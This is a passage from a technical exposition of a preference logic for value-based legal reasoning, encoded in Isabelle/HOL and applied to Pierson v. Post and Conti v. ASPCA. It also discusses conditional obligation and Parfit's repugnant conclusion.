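The logic cannot rank sets of basic values directly, because ≺ compares sets of worlds. It therefore uses a device from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of how objects share attributes. A relation records which basic values count in favour of which worlds, and two "derivation operators" use this relation to translate between sets of values and sets of worlds. If P is a set of basic values, P↓ is the set of worlds that have all of them. If X is a set of worlds, X↑ is the set of basic values that all of them share.

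In the epidemic example, let w₁ have freedom and security, w₂ only security, w₃ only freedom, and w₄ neither. Then {security}↓ is {w₁, w₂}, {freedom, security}↓ is {w₁}, and {w₁, w₂}↑ is {security}. Adding values to a set never enlarges the corresponding set of worlds. P is included in X↑ exactly when X is included in P↓, because both conditions require every world in X to have every value in P. This relationship between the two operators is called a Galois connection.

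The modeller can therefore define a principle as a set of values and rank it as a set of worlds. The legal encoding also attaches each value to one of the parties, so stability for the plaintiff and stability for the defendant are different propositions.

### Two candidates for ⊕

The obvious way to represent "reliance together with gain" would be the set of worlds that have both. Benzmüller and colleagues instead arrived at two candidates that are more inclusive:

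P ⊕₁ Q = (P ∩ Q)↓

P ⊕₂ Q = P↓ ∪ Q↓

The set P ⊕₁ Q contains every world that has all the basic values common to P and Q. The set P ⊕₂ Q contains every world that has all the basic values in P or all those in Q. Any world in P ⊕₂ Q is therefore also in P ⊕₁ Q.

The first candidate gives strange results when the principles share no values. The team translates its example, in which property and benefit outweigh certainty, as reliance and gain outweighing stability. Reliance consists of security and equality, and gain consists of utility and freedom. Their intersection is empty, and every world trivially has all the values in an empty set, so reliance ⊕₁ gain includes every world. Under AE, any principle would then rank below this combination as long as each of its worlds could be improved in some way. The team chose the second candidate for the final encoding, although this choice is easy to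 change.

### Three conditions on combining values

A, B and C stand for the sets of worlds that correspond to three values, and A ⊕ B is the union of A and B. Benzmüller and colleagues require any combination operator to meet two conditions and treat a third as optional.

- Right aggregation: if A ≺ B, then A ≺ B ⊕ C.
- Left aggregation: if A ⊕ C ≺ B, then A ≺ B.
- Union property (optional): if B ≺ A and C ≺ A, then B ⊕ C ≺ A.

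They also require that the converses of the first two conditions can fail. Otherwise, adding a value to one side could never make that side win or keep it from losing.

The AE lifting meets all three conditions. For right aggregation, suppose every A-world has a better B-world. That B-world is also in B ⊕ C, so A ≺ B ⊕ C. For left aggregation, suppose every world in A ⊕ C has a better B-world. A ⊕ C includes every A-world, so A ≺ B. For the union property, suppose every B-world and every C-world has a better A-world. Every world in B ⊕ C is a B-world or a C-world, so B ⊕ C ≺ A.

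The converses fail. Suppose a, b and c are the only worlds of values A, B and C, respectively. If b ≺ a ≺ c, then A ≺ B ⊕ C holds because of c, but A ≺ B does not. If a ≺ b ≺ c, then A ≺ B holds, but A ⊕ C ≺ B does not.

The other liftings each violate a condition, as small examples show.

| Lifting | Right aggregation | Left aggregation | Union property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EE | holds | fails if c ≺ b ≺ a | holds |
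| AA | fails if c ≺ a ≺ b | holds | holds |
| EA | holds | holds | fails if b ≺ a₁ and c ≺ a₂ |
| AE | holds | holds | holds |

EE fails because one bad C-world is enough to make A ⊕ C lose, even if A alone would not. AA fails because one bad C-world is enough to stop B ⊕ C from winning. In the EA example, A has two incomparable worlds, a₁ and a₂. One beats B and the other beats C, but neither beats both. This could not happen in a total ordering, because the better of a₁ and a₂ would beat both B and C. The argument for preferring AE to EA therefore depends on allowing incomparable worlds.

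The team also notes that only AE and EA are transitive. EE is far from transitive, while AA fails only in the technical case where no world has the middle value, because everything is then vacuously better and worse than that value.

Benzmüller and colleagues say they have no strong opinion on whether transitivity or the union property is correct. They chose the strict form of AE because the basic operators can express it exactly and other logicians have studied it thoroughly. These reasons make it a sensible starting point, but they aren't evidence that values combine in this way.

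### Can lesser values add up?

Bench-Capon and Sartor ask whether several lesser values can jointly defeat a greater one. In this logic, the question has a definite answer, which depends on what "lesser" means and whether the ordering is total.

Suppose first that "lesser" means only that neither B nor C alone outweighs A. Then, in a total ordering, B ⊕ C does not outweigh A either. Some A-world, a, has no better B-world, and some A-world, a′, has no better C-world. Because the ordering is total, a and a′ are comparable, and the better of them has no better world in B or in C. So A ≺ B ⊕ C fails.

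If worlds may be incomparable, B ⊕ C can outweigh A even when neither B nor C does. Suppose A has two worlds, a₁ and a₂, with a₁ ≺ b and a₂ ≺ c and no other comparisons. Every A-world has a better world in B ⊕ C, so A ≺ B ⊕ C. But B contains nothing better than a₂, and C contains nothing better than a₁, so neither alone outweighs A. Similarly, for the traveller who cannot compare the sea with the mountains, "train to the sea" and "train to the mountains" outweigh "coach" only when combined.

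People don't usually think of reasons adding up this way. The two train trips are never weighed together against a single coach trip, and no one can take both. When lawyers argue that reliance and gain together outweigh stability, they normally mean that a ruling that serves both is better than one that serves only stability. The logic can represent such a ruling, but a world with both reliance and gain is already a reliance-world. If it is better than the best stability-world, then stability ≺ reliance is also true, even though it took both values to make that world better.

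Suppose that "lesser" means that A outweighs B and A outweighs C. The union property then implies that A outweighs B ⊕ C. In a finite model, B ⊕ C cannot also outweigh A. If it did, transitivity would give A ≺ A, so every A-world would have a better A-world, which is impossible if the number of A-worlds is finite and nonzero. The same argument works for any number of lesser values.

The union property comes from work on likelihood. Halpern (1997), in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, points out that if one world outranks each of N others, it outranks all of them together "no matter how large N is". Ordinary probability lacks this property, since a horse can be more likely to win than each of its rivals and still be more likely to lose than to win. Halpern therefore suggests reading such a relation as "much more likely", and places it closer to possibility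 theory, in which a set is as possible as its most possible member.

Halpern also derives the union property from a condition called the qualitative property. In the present notation, if C ≺ A ⊕ B and B ≺ A ⊕ C, then B ⊕ C ≺ A. That is, if A and B together outweigh C, and A and C together outweigh B, then A alone outweighs B and C together. To derive the union property, we assume that A outweighs B and C separately. Right aggregation then gives both assumptions of the qualitative property, so A outweighs B and C together.

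The encoding uses the same ≺ for every pair of values. Reading ≺ as "much more important" is reasonable for some pairs, since many people think that no number of mild headaches outweighs a death. But when values have similar weight, it seems natural for two to outweigh one. A modeller who thinks that A slightly outweighs B and slightly outweighs C, but does not outweigh B and C together, cannot express this consistently with ⊕.

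### Can one value spoil another?

Bench-Capon and Sartor also asked whether promoting two values together can be worse than promoting either one. Right aggregation in effect rules this out in advance, because if B outweighs A, then B ⊕ C also outweighs A, whatever C is. Similarly, under left aggregation, adding C to A never makes A easier to outweigh.

Suppose two medicines each cure a patient but together poison him. The worst world is the one where he takes both, the next worst is the one where he takes neither, and the best are the two where he takes only one. "Neither" ≺ "first medicine" is true, because for every world where he takes neither, there is a better one where he takes the first. So "neither" ≺ "first medicine" ⊕ "second medicine" is also true, even though taking both is the worst outcome. AE requires only a sufficiently good world on the preferred side, so the bad worlds there,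 including the one where he is poisoned, don't affect the result.

The language can still describe the poisoning if the modeller uses plain "and" instead of ⊕. The formula ("first medicine" ∧ "second medicine") ≺ "neither", which compares the worlds with both medicines to those with none, is true. But if ⊕ meant "and", right aggregation would fail in this example. The operator therefore can't both satisfy right aggregation and represent values that spoil each other.

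The encoding has a separate notion of value conflict. A world is conflicted for a party if it has all four basic values for that party, as happens when individual choice and reliance both apply. The encoding distinguishes conflict from logical contradiction so that a theory can describe a conflict without implying every statement. But the definition of ≺ does not refer to conflict, and a conflicted world may be at the top of the ordering.

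A different lifting could take a bad combination into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic describes a 2021 proposal by Shi and Sun, based on the Egli–Milner order. B is at least as good as A if every A-world has a B-world at least as good and every B-world has an A-world no better than it. Because the second requirement depends on the worst worlds, adding C to B can undo B's advantage if it introduces a world worse than every A-world. Right aggregation therefore fails, which may be a reason to question right aggregation as much as the lifting.

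### When both values are present

The AE lifting has an awkward consequence when values overlap, as in the epidemic example. Freedom ≺ Health holds only if there is a better health-world for each freedom-world. For w₁, which has both values, the only candidate is w₂. The preference therefore implies w₁ ≺ w₂, so a travel ban that works would be better than free travel with a fading outbreak, which even defenders of a lockdown don't believe.

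The weak form, Freedom ⪯ Health, has the opposite problem. If w₁, which has both values, is at least as good as every other world, then Freedom ⪯ Health and Health ⪯ Freedom are both true, regardless of how w₂ and w₃ compare.

In general, if A ≺ B holds in a finite model, no best world is an A-world. Holding other things equal does not help, because w₁ causes trouble through freedom and health themselves. The modeller can avoid the problem with Halldén's and von Wright's principle and write

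(Freedom ∧ ¬Health) ≺ (Health ∧ ¬Freedom)

which requires only w₃ ≺ w₂. The definition of ≺ that Benzmüller and colleagues adopted doesn't include this restriction, so a modeller has to add it wherever two values can be realised together.

### Conditions and exceptions

The condition in a conditional value preference does not restrict the preference to worlds where the condition holds. The truth of Freedom ≺ Health depends on the whole ordering, not on the world where we evaluate it, so it is true at every world of a model or at none. The rule "if there is an epidemic, then Freedom ≺ Health" applies to every world in the model. If even one world has an epidemic, the preference holds there and therefore at every other world, including those without an epidemic.

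Suppose a modeller adds the rule "if there is no epidemic, then Health ≺ Freedom". In a finite model that contains both kinds of world, both preferences are then true in every world. Transitivity gives Freedom ≺ Freedom and Health ≺ Health, which hold only if no world has freedom or health. The axioms are consistent, and Nitpick could find a model for them, but no such model describes a society that values freedom in ordinary years and health in an epidemic.

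One remedy is to put the condition inside the comparison, for example by ranking "epidemic and freedom" below "epidemic and health". The two rules then compare different worlds and no longer interfere. Another remedy is to let the betterness ordering vary from world to world, which would require a different logic.

Benzmüller and colleagues also discuss rules with exceptions. They used ordinary "if … then" for their legal rules, and found it sufficient for their examples, but they expect realistic cases to need a defeasible conditional, which tolerates exceptions. The one they define, following Craig Boutilier's work from 1994, is

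A ⇒ B := U(A → ◇⪯(A ∧ □⪯(A → B)))

A ⇒ B means that from every A-world we can reach an A-world at least as good, above which every A-world is a B-world. In finite models, this means that B is true at all the best A-worlds. Suppose people should stay at home in an epidemic, but should leave the house if it is on fire. With an ordinary conditional, these two rules imply that no house ever burns during an epidemic. With ⇒ they are compatible, because in the best epidemic worlds nothing is on fire and people stay at home, while in the best epidemic worlds with a fire they leave. Logics of conditional obligation use the same idea.

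But this conditional cannot create exceptions to a value preference. If there is an epidemic anywhere in the model, "epidemic ⇒ (Freedom ≺ Health)" requires Freedom ≺ Health to be true at some world, and therefore at every world. So ⇒ gives the same result here as the ordinary conditional. ⇒ would make a difference for rules that lead from facts to other facts or to a decision. To make the preferences defeasible, the modeller would have to change how ≺ works.

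Halpern's conditional, which Benzmüller and colleagues describe as equivalent to ⇒, shows how close ⇒ is to the AE lifting. In Halpern's version, A ⇒ B holds if there are no A-worlds or if A ∧ B outranks A ∧ ¬B. For one side to outrank the other, each world on the losing side must have a better world on the winning side, as in AE, and no world on the losing side may be better than that second world. The added requirement matters only in infinite models. If A-worlds get better without end, every A-world has a better A-world, so plain AE ranks A above itself. The added requirement prevents this because each of those better worlds is itself worse than another A-world.

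### Writing the logic inside another logic

Benzmüller and colleagues knew of no theorem prover for this preference logic, so they embedded the logic in higher-order logic (HOL) instead of writing a prover from scratch. *Value-Oriented Legal Argumentation in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2021) gives an earlier account of the technical work.

The method works by treating a formula as a function. The function takes a world and returns "true" or "false", depending on whether the formula holds there. In the usual notation, λw. … stands for the function that assigns to each world w whatever follows the dot. The main definitions then take one line each:

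A ∧ B := λw. (A w ∧ B w)

◇≺ A := λw. ∃v. (w ≺ v ∧ A v)

valid(A) := ∀w. A w

On the right-hand side, ∧ is HOL's own "and", ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". The modeller also declares a relation ⪯ on worlds and adds two axioms, which make it reflexive and transitive. She needs no further axioms for the preference logic, because its laws become ordinary theorems about worlds. For example, Isabelle derives the law that ◇≺◇⪯ A implies ◇≺ A from the transitivity of ⪯. A value preference likewise becomes a plain statement about the ordering:

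∀s. (A s → ∃t. (B t ∧ s ≺ t))

This is the lowest part of a wider method called LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology". LogiKEy arranges a project in four layers, which from bottom to top are HOL, the chosen logic, a theory of the subject, such as Lomfeld's values, and particular cases. If a case gives an implausible result, the team can revise any layer except HOL. For example, to replace the union in ⊕ with an intersection, the team edits one definition and reruns the tests. Because so much can be revised, it helps to fix conditions such as right aggregation before looking at any verdicts.

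Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) argue in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that interpreting every logic in classical HOL commits nobody to a view about which logic is correct, though some philosophers might object that it treats classical logic as the one true logic. They use HOL because it is expressive and has good automatic tools. They also report that the method helped test a rival foundation. When researchers encoded the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects in HOL, they discovered that a known paradox had returned unnoticed.

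### Does the encoding match the logic?

An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when HOL proves its translation. If one direction of this equivalence fails, Isabelle may prove a formula that is not a theorem of the preference logic. If the other fails, Nitpick may report a countermodel to one of its theorems.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no proof system can prove every truth of HOL under its standard interpretation. Logicians therefore usually measure provers against a broader class of interpretations, called Henkin models, for which complete proof systems exist. Benzmüller and colleagues sketch a proof of faithfulness with respect to this class by matching each model of the preference logic with a Henkin model.

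They also tested the embedding against the 2009 paper. Isabelle proved the logic's axioms and many of the theorems that van Benthem, Girard and Roy state, but Nitpick found countermodels to a few of their claims. These could come from an error in either the encoding or the paper, so they would need checking by hand.

Until recently, the proofs of faithfulness existed only on paper. They were difficult to formalize because the embedding above is "shallow". It represents a formula such as ◇≺ A directly as a function on worlds, so Isabelle has no separate formula to compare with its meaning. A "deep" embedding stores formulas as data, built up symbol by symbol, and defines a function that evaluates them. It allows proofs about the syntax of a logic, but these usually proceed by induction on the structure of formulas, which is harder for automatic provers.

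*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) showed how to define deep and shallow embeddings of propositional modal logic side by side, so that Isabelle can prove, largely automatically, that they agree. It also gives evidence that the most minimal shallow version is better suited to some reasoning tasks than the alternatives. This is encouraging for the preference encoding, which is minimal in the same sense. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extended the technique to logics with quantifiers over individuals, using one deep and two shallow embeddings with machine-checked proofs that they agree. Uncountable domains of individuals were an obstacle, and the paper overcomes it with a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which lets logicians replace a very large model with a smaller one.

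*Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, May 2026) reported that the combined technique had so far covered propositional and first-order modal logic, and named higher-order modal logic as a priority. The preference logic has two linked betterness operators and one that ranges over all worlds, so its faithfulness still rests on the paper proof and the tests. Extending the technique to the logic's propositional part looks feasible, since each of these operators has the same basic form as those already covered. The quantified version matters too, because the legal encodings contain general statements about all animals and both parties.

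## Two disputes over wild animals, decided by a theorem prover

Researchers in AI and law have long used old property disputes about animals as test problems, because the rulings seem to depend on which value the court puts first. Benzmüller and colleagues tested their preference logic on two of these disputes.

In Pierson v. Post (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson, who knew about the chase, killed the fox and took it away. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Encoding Legal Balancing*, recount that a local court ruled for Post and that the New York Supreme Court of Judicature reversed. The majority held that a person comes to own a wild animal by taking physical possession of it, not by pursuit alone, because possession makes clear who owns what. The dissenting opinion favoured Post, citing the public benefit of hunters killing foxes, which damage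 farms.

Conti v. ASPCA concerned Chester, a parrot that belonged to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Chester escaped, Conti caught him, and the ASPCA reclaimed him. The court ruled for the ASPCA on the grounds that the owner of a domestic animal keeps ownership as long as she has not stopped caring for it.

### Values that belong to a party

Lomfeld places his four basic values at the ends of two axes. Freedom (individual autonomy) is opposite security (public order), and utility (economic welfare) is opposite equality (equal treatment and a fair distribution). He drew up this map by comparing the reasons given in legislation, judgments, textbooks and scholarship, mostly from Western legal systems. The map doesn't rank the values, so legal systems with different priorities can use it.

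In the encoding, stability and efficiency are the same set, {security, utility}, and every value belongs to a party, as in Stability(Pierson).

In symbols, the definition of a value conflict for party x is:

Conflict(x) := Freedom(x) ∧ Security(x) ∧ Utility(x) ∧ Equality(x)

Isabelle proved that choice and reliance for the same party always produce a conflict, as do responsibility and stability. Choice and stability don't always produce one, because equality may be missing. This is a little odd, since they are the principles that clash in Pierson v. Post. Opposing principles for different parties don't produce a conflict either. The conflict predicate can therefore show that one party's theory includes every value at once, but it doesn't describe the dispute between the parties.

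Nitpick confirmed that a conflict is not a contradiction by finding a one-world model in which the plaintiff has all four values and the defendant has none.

### Four rules and five links

In the following rules, x stands for either party and y for the other. As before, A ≺ B means that for every A-world there is a better B-world, and ⊕ takes the union of two sets of worlds.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
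| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | If someone takes an animal, stability for the defendant outweighs stability for the plaintiff. | Animal → Stability(plaintiff) ≺ Stability(defendant) |
| R2 | If the animal is wild, stability for one party outweighs individual choice for the other. | Wild → Choice(y) ≺ Stability(x) |
| R3 | If the animal is domestic, reliance and responsibility for one party together outweigh stability for the other. | Domestic → Stability(y) ≺ Reliance(x) ⊕ Responsibility(x) |
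| R4 | If one party owns the land and the other acts out of malice, the owner's responsibility and reliance together outweigh stability for the other. | Malice(y) ∧ Own(x) → Stability(y) ≺ Responsibility(x) ⊕ Reliance(x) |

Benzmüller and colleagues describe R1 to R3 as defaults, which decide a case if no more specific precedent or statute applies. R4 represents a precedent, the early eighteenth-century English case Keeble v. Hickeringill.

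These rules rank principles, but a court has to rule for a party. A schema called "Promotes" connects the two. It takes some facts F, a decision D and a principle V:

Promotes(F, D, V) := F → □≺(D ↔ ◇≺V)

If the facts hold, then at every better world the court takes decision D exactly when some still better world has V. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor take this to mean that the admissibility of promoting V both implies and justifies the decision. The encoding assumes five such links.

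| Link | If party x … | … then a ruling for … | … promotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | intends to possess the animal | x | Choice(x) |
| F2 | acts out of malice | y | Responsibility(x) |
| F3 | possesses the animal | x | Stability(x) |
| F4 | is responsible for its maintenance | x | Responsibility(x) |
| F5 | owns it | x | Reliance(x) |

A further axiom requires the court to rule for exactly one party.

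### From the fox to the verdict

Pierson's side bases its argument on these facts: the animal is a fox, it roams free and is not a pet, Post pursues it, and Pierson captures it.

1. A fox is an animal, and a free-roaming animal that is not a pet is not domestic. Capturing such an animal counts as taking a wild animal.
2. R2 therefore gives Choice(Post) ≺ Stability(Pierson).
3. So if some better world has choice for Post, a better world also has stability for Pierson. This is true from any starting point.
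4. Pursuit implies an intention to possess. By F1, at every better world the court rules for Post exactly when a still better world has choice for Post.
5. Capture implies possession. By F3, at every better world the court rules for Pierson exactly when a still better world has stability for Pierson.
6. The court must rule for one of them, so at every better world at least one of these two principles is available higher up. By step 3, stability for Pierson is available in either case.
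7. By step 5, the court rules for Pierson at every better world.

The conclusion, □≺ For(Pierson), is a recommendation. It doesn't imply that the actual court follows it.

One implication of the argument fits poorly with the idea of outweighing in Lomfeld's theory, where a principle can lose to another and remain valid. Since the court never rules for Post at a better world, F1 implies that no still better world has choice for Post, so the losing principle is absent from all the relevant worlds.

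Sledgehammer found a proof of this verdict automatically. It also proved a ruling for the ASPCA and, from different premises, a ruling for Post. Benzmüller and colleagues also wrote a readable version of each proof in Isabelle.

| Verdict | Value rule | Links | Background facts about animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| for Pierson | R2 | F1, F3 | foxes are animals; free-roaming animals that are not pets are not domestic |
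| for the ASPCA | R3 | F3, F4, F5 | parrots are animals; pet animals are domestic |
| for Post | a new rule about hunting | F1, F3 and a new link | none |

All three proofs also use the transitivity of betterness and the axiom that the court rules for exactly one party. None uses R1, R4 or F2. The encoding treats the ASPCA as the plaintiff, although the name of the case suggests that Conti sued. This does not affect the proof, since R1 is the only rule that treats plaintiffs and defendants differently.

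Of the two actual rulings, only the one for the ASPCA involves ⊕. Under R3, for every world with stability for Conti there is a better world with reliance *or* responsibility for the ASPCA. The proof therefore needs both F4 and F5, so that either principle leads to a ruling for the ASPCA. The two principles work as alternatives, and nothing in the proof represents two reasons as weighing more than one.

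### Models without better worlds

Nitpick confirmed that each side's premises are consistent. For Pierson's premises, it found a three-world model in which the court rules for Pierson in every world, and another model in which the court rules for Post in every world. The second model doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem only concerns better worlds.

However, these models contain no better worlds, because in any finite model the facts of the fox case can hold only at a world with nothing above it. Suppose there were worlds above the disputed one. Because there are finitely many, at least one of them, v, has no world above it. F1 therefore excludes a ruling for Post at v, and F3 excludes a ruling for Pierson. But the court must rule for one of them, so v cannot exist.

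In a finite model, then, there is no better world, so it is vacuously true that the court rules for Pierson at every better world, and also that it rules for Post at every better world. Nitpick's models make the facts true at all three worlds, so no world is better than another. R2 holds in these models only because no world has individual choice for either party. The same argument applies to the parrot case, with F5 in place of F1.

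The theorem also covers infinite models, so it is not empty. Suppose the worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each better than the one before. The facts of the fox case hold at all of them, every world has stability for Pierson and no other principle, and the court always rules for Pierson. If nobody owns the animal, maintains it or acts out of malice, all the axioms hold, and Pierson wins at better worlds that do exist. Post wins at none of them, so the structure also confirms a remark by Benzmüller and Fuenmayor that no valid argument for Post follows from Pierson's premises. Nitpick could not have found this structure, because it searches only finite ones.

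Lomfeld checked Nitpick's structures, supplied the legal background and pointed out distinctions that the encoding needed. An expert can use these structures to notice a missing fact about foxes or a badly defined value. But a finite model of either case cannot show one value outweighing another, because it contains no world better than the disputed one.

Replacing the inner ◇≺ in "Promotes" with ◇⪯ would help. The principle would then only have to be available at a world at least as good, and the proof for Pierson would still work. A model with just two worlds, the better of which has stability for Pierson, would satisfy the axioms.

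### The losing side's theory

Benzmüller and colleagues also built a theory for Post. On this theory, a fox that a professional hunter is chasing with hounds does not count as roaming free, so R2 does not apply. Post's side adds a rule based on the dissenting opinion:

Hunting → Stability(y) ≺ Efficiency(x) ⊕ Choice(x)

It also adds the premise that a ruling for the hunter promotes efficiency. From these premises, Sledgehammer proved a ruling for Post in about 20 seconds, and Nitpick again found them consistent.

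Because the encoding merges stability with efficiency, the new link connects a ruling for Post to Stability(Post), the same connection that F3 makes for a party who already has the animal. Benzmüller and colleagues considered this simplification sufficient for their cases, but in effect it gives a hunter in pursuit the value that comes with possession, which is what the court had to decide.

R1 makes matters worse because it applies whenever someone takes an animal, and Pierson took one. If we add this fact to Post's premises, R1 gives Stability(Post) ≺ Stability(Pierson). Whenever stability for Post is available, so is stability for Pierson, and a ruling for Pierson follows at every better world. The premises then imply both verdicts. Post's argument avoids this only because, in the encoding, the capture of a fox does not imply that someone took an animal. R1 would not cause this conflict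 if a third axis separated efficiency from stability.

### Were the axioms fitted to the rulings?

Benzmüller and colleagues say they developed the "Promotes" schema through many rounds of encoding, testing and "debugging" on these wild animal cases, so the known rulings cannot test it independently. The value rules R2 and R3 also come from the rulings. R2 expresses the majority's reason for ruling for Pierson, and R3 expresses the court's reason for ruling for the ASPCA, so each proof starts from a preference taken from the decision it is supposed to explain. The team's claim to have predicted the outcomes is therefore too strong.

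They reply by appealing to reflective equilibrium, in which theory and judgement are meant to change together. They follow Bench-Capon and Sartor in treating a legal argument as the construction of a theory. A lawyer with a hard case builds a theory that produces the result she wants, then tries to persuade the court that it is better than her opponent's. On this view, a theory that failed to imply the known rulings would be unfinished.

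This is a reasonable defence of the encoding as a way to write out arguments. The encoding shows, for instance, that Pierson and Post can agree about what follows from pursuit and capture while disagreeing about whether the fox was roaming free and whether hunting deserves special protection. But the same method produced a valid proof for each side, and the software can't be used to determine whose premises are right.

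To test the theory on unseen cases, the team would have to fix the definitions of ≺, ⊕ and "Promotes", the four rules and the five links in advance. Someone who doesn't know the rulings should then translate the facts, since a decision as small as whether a hunted fox "roams free" can settle the outcome. For each case, the prover should look for a proof for each party, and cases with two proofs or none should count as failures. The team should also compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as "The owner wins, and if there is no owner, whoever has the animal wins", which gets both the fox and the parrot right.

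R4 suggests that such a test could uncover errors. It ranks the *owner's* responsibility above the other party's stability, but F2 connects a ruling for the owner to the responsibility of the *malicious* party. Malice and ownership therefore don't imply a ruling for the owner, although R4 is meant to represent a precedent in the owner's favour. The encoding also uses the same predicate for owning the land in R4 and owning the parrot in Conti. Neither problem affected the published proofs, because none of them uses R4.

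Popov v. Hayashi, a dispute over a valuable baseball, would be another useful case, and other researchers have already modelled it. The judge ordered the two men to split the proceeds from selling the ball. The encoding cannot represent that ruling because it requires the court to find for exactly one party.

### When a precedent should override a default

Lawyers mainly escape an unfavourable rule either by distinguishing the case, which means arguing that its facts fall outside the rule, or by asking the court to overrule the rule or make an exception. Post's theory is an example of distinguishing, because it includes the claim that the fox was not roaming free.

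Suppose instead that Post's lawyer admits that the fox was wild but argues that hunting is an exception, so she keeps R2 and adds the hunting rule. Both rules apply, because an ordinary "if … then" has no exceptions and adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The prover can derive that the court rules for both Pierson and Post at every better world. Since the court can't rule for both, there are no better worlds, even in infinite models. The premises are still consistent, but they no longer support one ruling over the other.

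The lawyer can restore her verdict only by deleting R2 or restricting its condition by hand. R1 to R3 therefore do not behave as "defaults" in the encoding, although Benzmüller and colleagues want them to.

They propose the defeasible conditional ⇒ for realistic cases, but the previous section showed that it cannot create exceptions to a value preference. They also suggest embedding a separate conditional logic. Many such logics let a more specific rule override a more general one, so a rule about hunting wild animals could override R2. But the hunting rule as written is no more specific than R2, since people can take wild animals without hunting and can hunt animals that are not wild. A logic that relies on specificity alone would leave Post's case undecided until someone stated which rule takes priority.

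## Conditional obligation and Parfit's repugnant conclusion

Isabelle/HOL can already run some conditional logics that allow exceptions. One is system E, which Lennart Åqvist designed for conditional obligations. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) encoded it with several extensions and used it to examine a puzzle about population size from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

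### Duties and the best outcomes

In system E, O(D/C) means that D is obligatory given C, and it is true when D holds in all the best C-worlds. P(D/C) means that D is permitted given C, and it is true when D holds in at least one of the best C-worlds. In the seaside town, for example, none of the best worlds contains a dog, but all the best worlds with a dog have a fence.

The "best" C-worlds can be the optimal ones or the maximal ones. A C-world is optimal if it is at least as good as every C-world, and maximal if no C-world is strictly better. The two differ only when some worlds are incomparable. Suppose C is the condition that a government cannot have both free travel and a fading outbreak. The C-worlds are then a travel ban that works (w₂), free travel with a spreading disease (w₃) and a ban that fails (w₄). If w₂ and w₃ are incomparable and both better than w₄, then both are maximal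 and neither is optimal.

On the maximal reading, the government may either ban travel or leave it free. On the optimal reading, there are no best worlds, so any statement about all of them is vacuously true. Everything is therefore obligatory, including both banning travel and not banning it.

Many logicians avoid this by assuming that every condition that can be met has a best world. David Lewis rejected that assumption because worlds might get better without end. On his rule, D is obligatory given C if D holds in some C-world (a world where C holds) and in every C-world at least as good as that one. D is also obligatory if there are no C-worlds. In the epidemic example, the rule makes both a ban and free travel obligatory, but not a failed ban. The government faces a conflict of duties, but its other duties are unaffected.

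### Exceptions without prohibitions

Like the defeasible conditional ⇒, system E can contain both a general rule and an exception without contradiction. It is less good at determining which rules carry over to special cases. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty in which diners should not eat with their fingers and should put their napkins on their laps, but should eat with their fingers if they get asparagus.

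Someone who knows only the first rule will apply it to asparagus too. Someone who knows all three will make an exception for asparagus but still use a napkin. System E supports neither inference. It also implies, unwantedly, that diners ought not to get asparagus at all. If one of the best worlds contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus-worlds, so the diners in it would eat with their fingers. But nobody eats with their fingers in any of the best worlds, so none of them contains asparagus.

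Parent solves this with two rankings, one for how normal a world is and one for how good it is. One world is at least as good as another if every duty violated in the first is also violated in the second. A general duty doesn't count as violated where a more specific duty overrides it, so eating asparagus with one's fingers is as good as eating something else with cutlery. To check whether D is obligatory given C, we compare the most normal worlds where C and D are both true with the most normal worlds where C is true but D is false. D is obligatory if the first group contains a world such that no world in the second group is at least as good.

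If the modeller adds that diners don't normally get asparagus, the system gives the expected answers. The general rule against eating with fingers still holds, because worlds with asparagus are too unusual to count when we evaluate it. The napkin rule also applies when asparagus is served, and the system doesn't derive a duty to avoid asparagus. Adding a rule can also make the system withdraw an earlier conclusion.

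One duty overrides another only if the two conflict, the overriding duty has a strictly narrower condition, and it is not a rule about what to do after breaking the other duty. "If you kill, kill gently" therefore doesn't override "Do not kill". These conditions would not settle Post's case, since overriding still depends on specificity. Parent leaves explicit priorities between duties and an encoding of the system in Isabelle/HOL to future work.

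### The mere addition argument

Parfit's puzzle concerns which of several possible populations would be best. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, population A⁺ contains everyone in A and an equal number of people who are less well off. In the illustrative numbers that follow, a welfare of 0 marks the point below which a life is not worth living.

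| Population | Size and welfare | Average welfare | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| A⁺ | 10 billion people at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 75 | 1,500 billion |
| B | 20 billion people at 80 | 80 | 1,600 billion |

Many people find each of these judgements compelling:

- A ⪯ A⁺. The extra people have lives worth living and nobody else is worse off, so adding them does not make things worse.
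- A⁺ ≺ B. The two populations are the same size, but B has higher average and total welfare, and it has no inequality.
- B ≺ A. Everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

If "better than" is transitive, the first two judgements imply A ≺ B, which contradicts the third.

We can repeat these steps from B. We add 20 billion people at 40, then level all 40 billion to 64. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about ten quadrillion people with welfare just above 1, and transitivity implies that this population, Z, is better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, there is a much larger one that would be better, although its members' lives are barely worth living.

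Far more people would reject A ≺ Z than A ≺ B. Parent and Benzmüller accept B ≺ A on the grounds that anyone who denied it would, by the same reasoning, have to deny that A is better than Z. But this argument relies on transitivity to combine many small comparisons into a large one. Someone who rejects transitivity can consistently hold that B is no worse than A and that Z is much worse than A. The short version of the puzzle therefore loses some of its force against people who reject transitivity.

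### What the provers found

Parent and Benzmüller represent each population as a proposition. The encoding contains no population sizes or welfare levels, so the software cannot check that B has more welfare than A⁺. It receives the three judgements as axioms.

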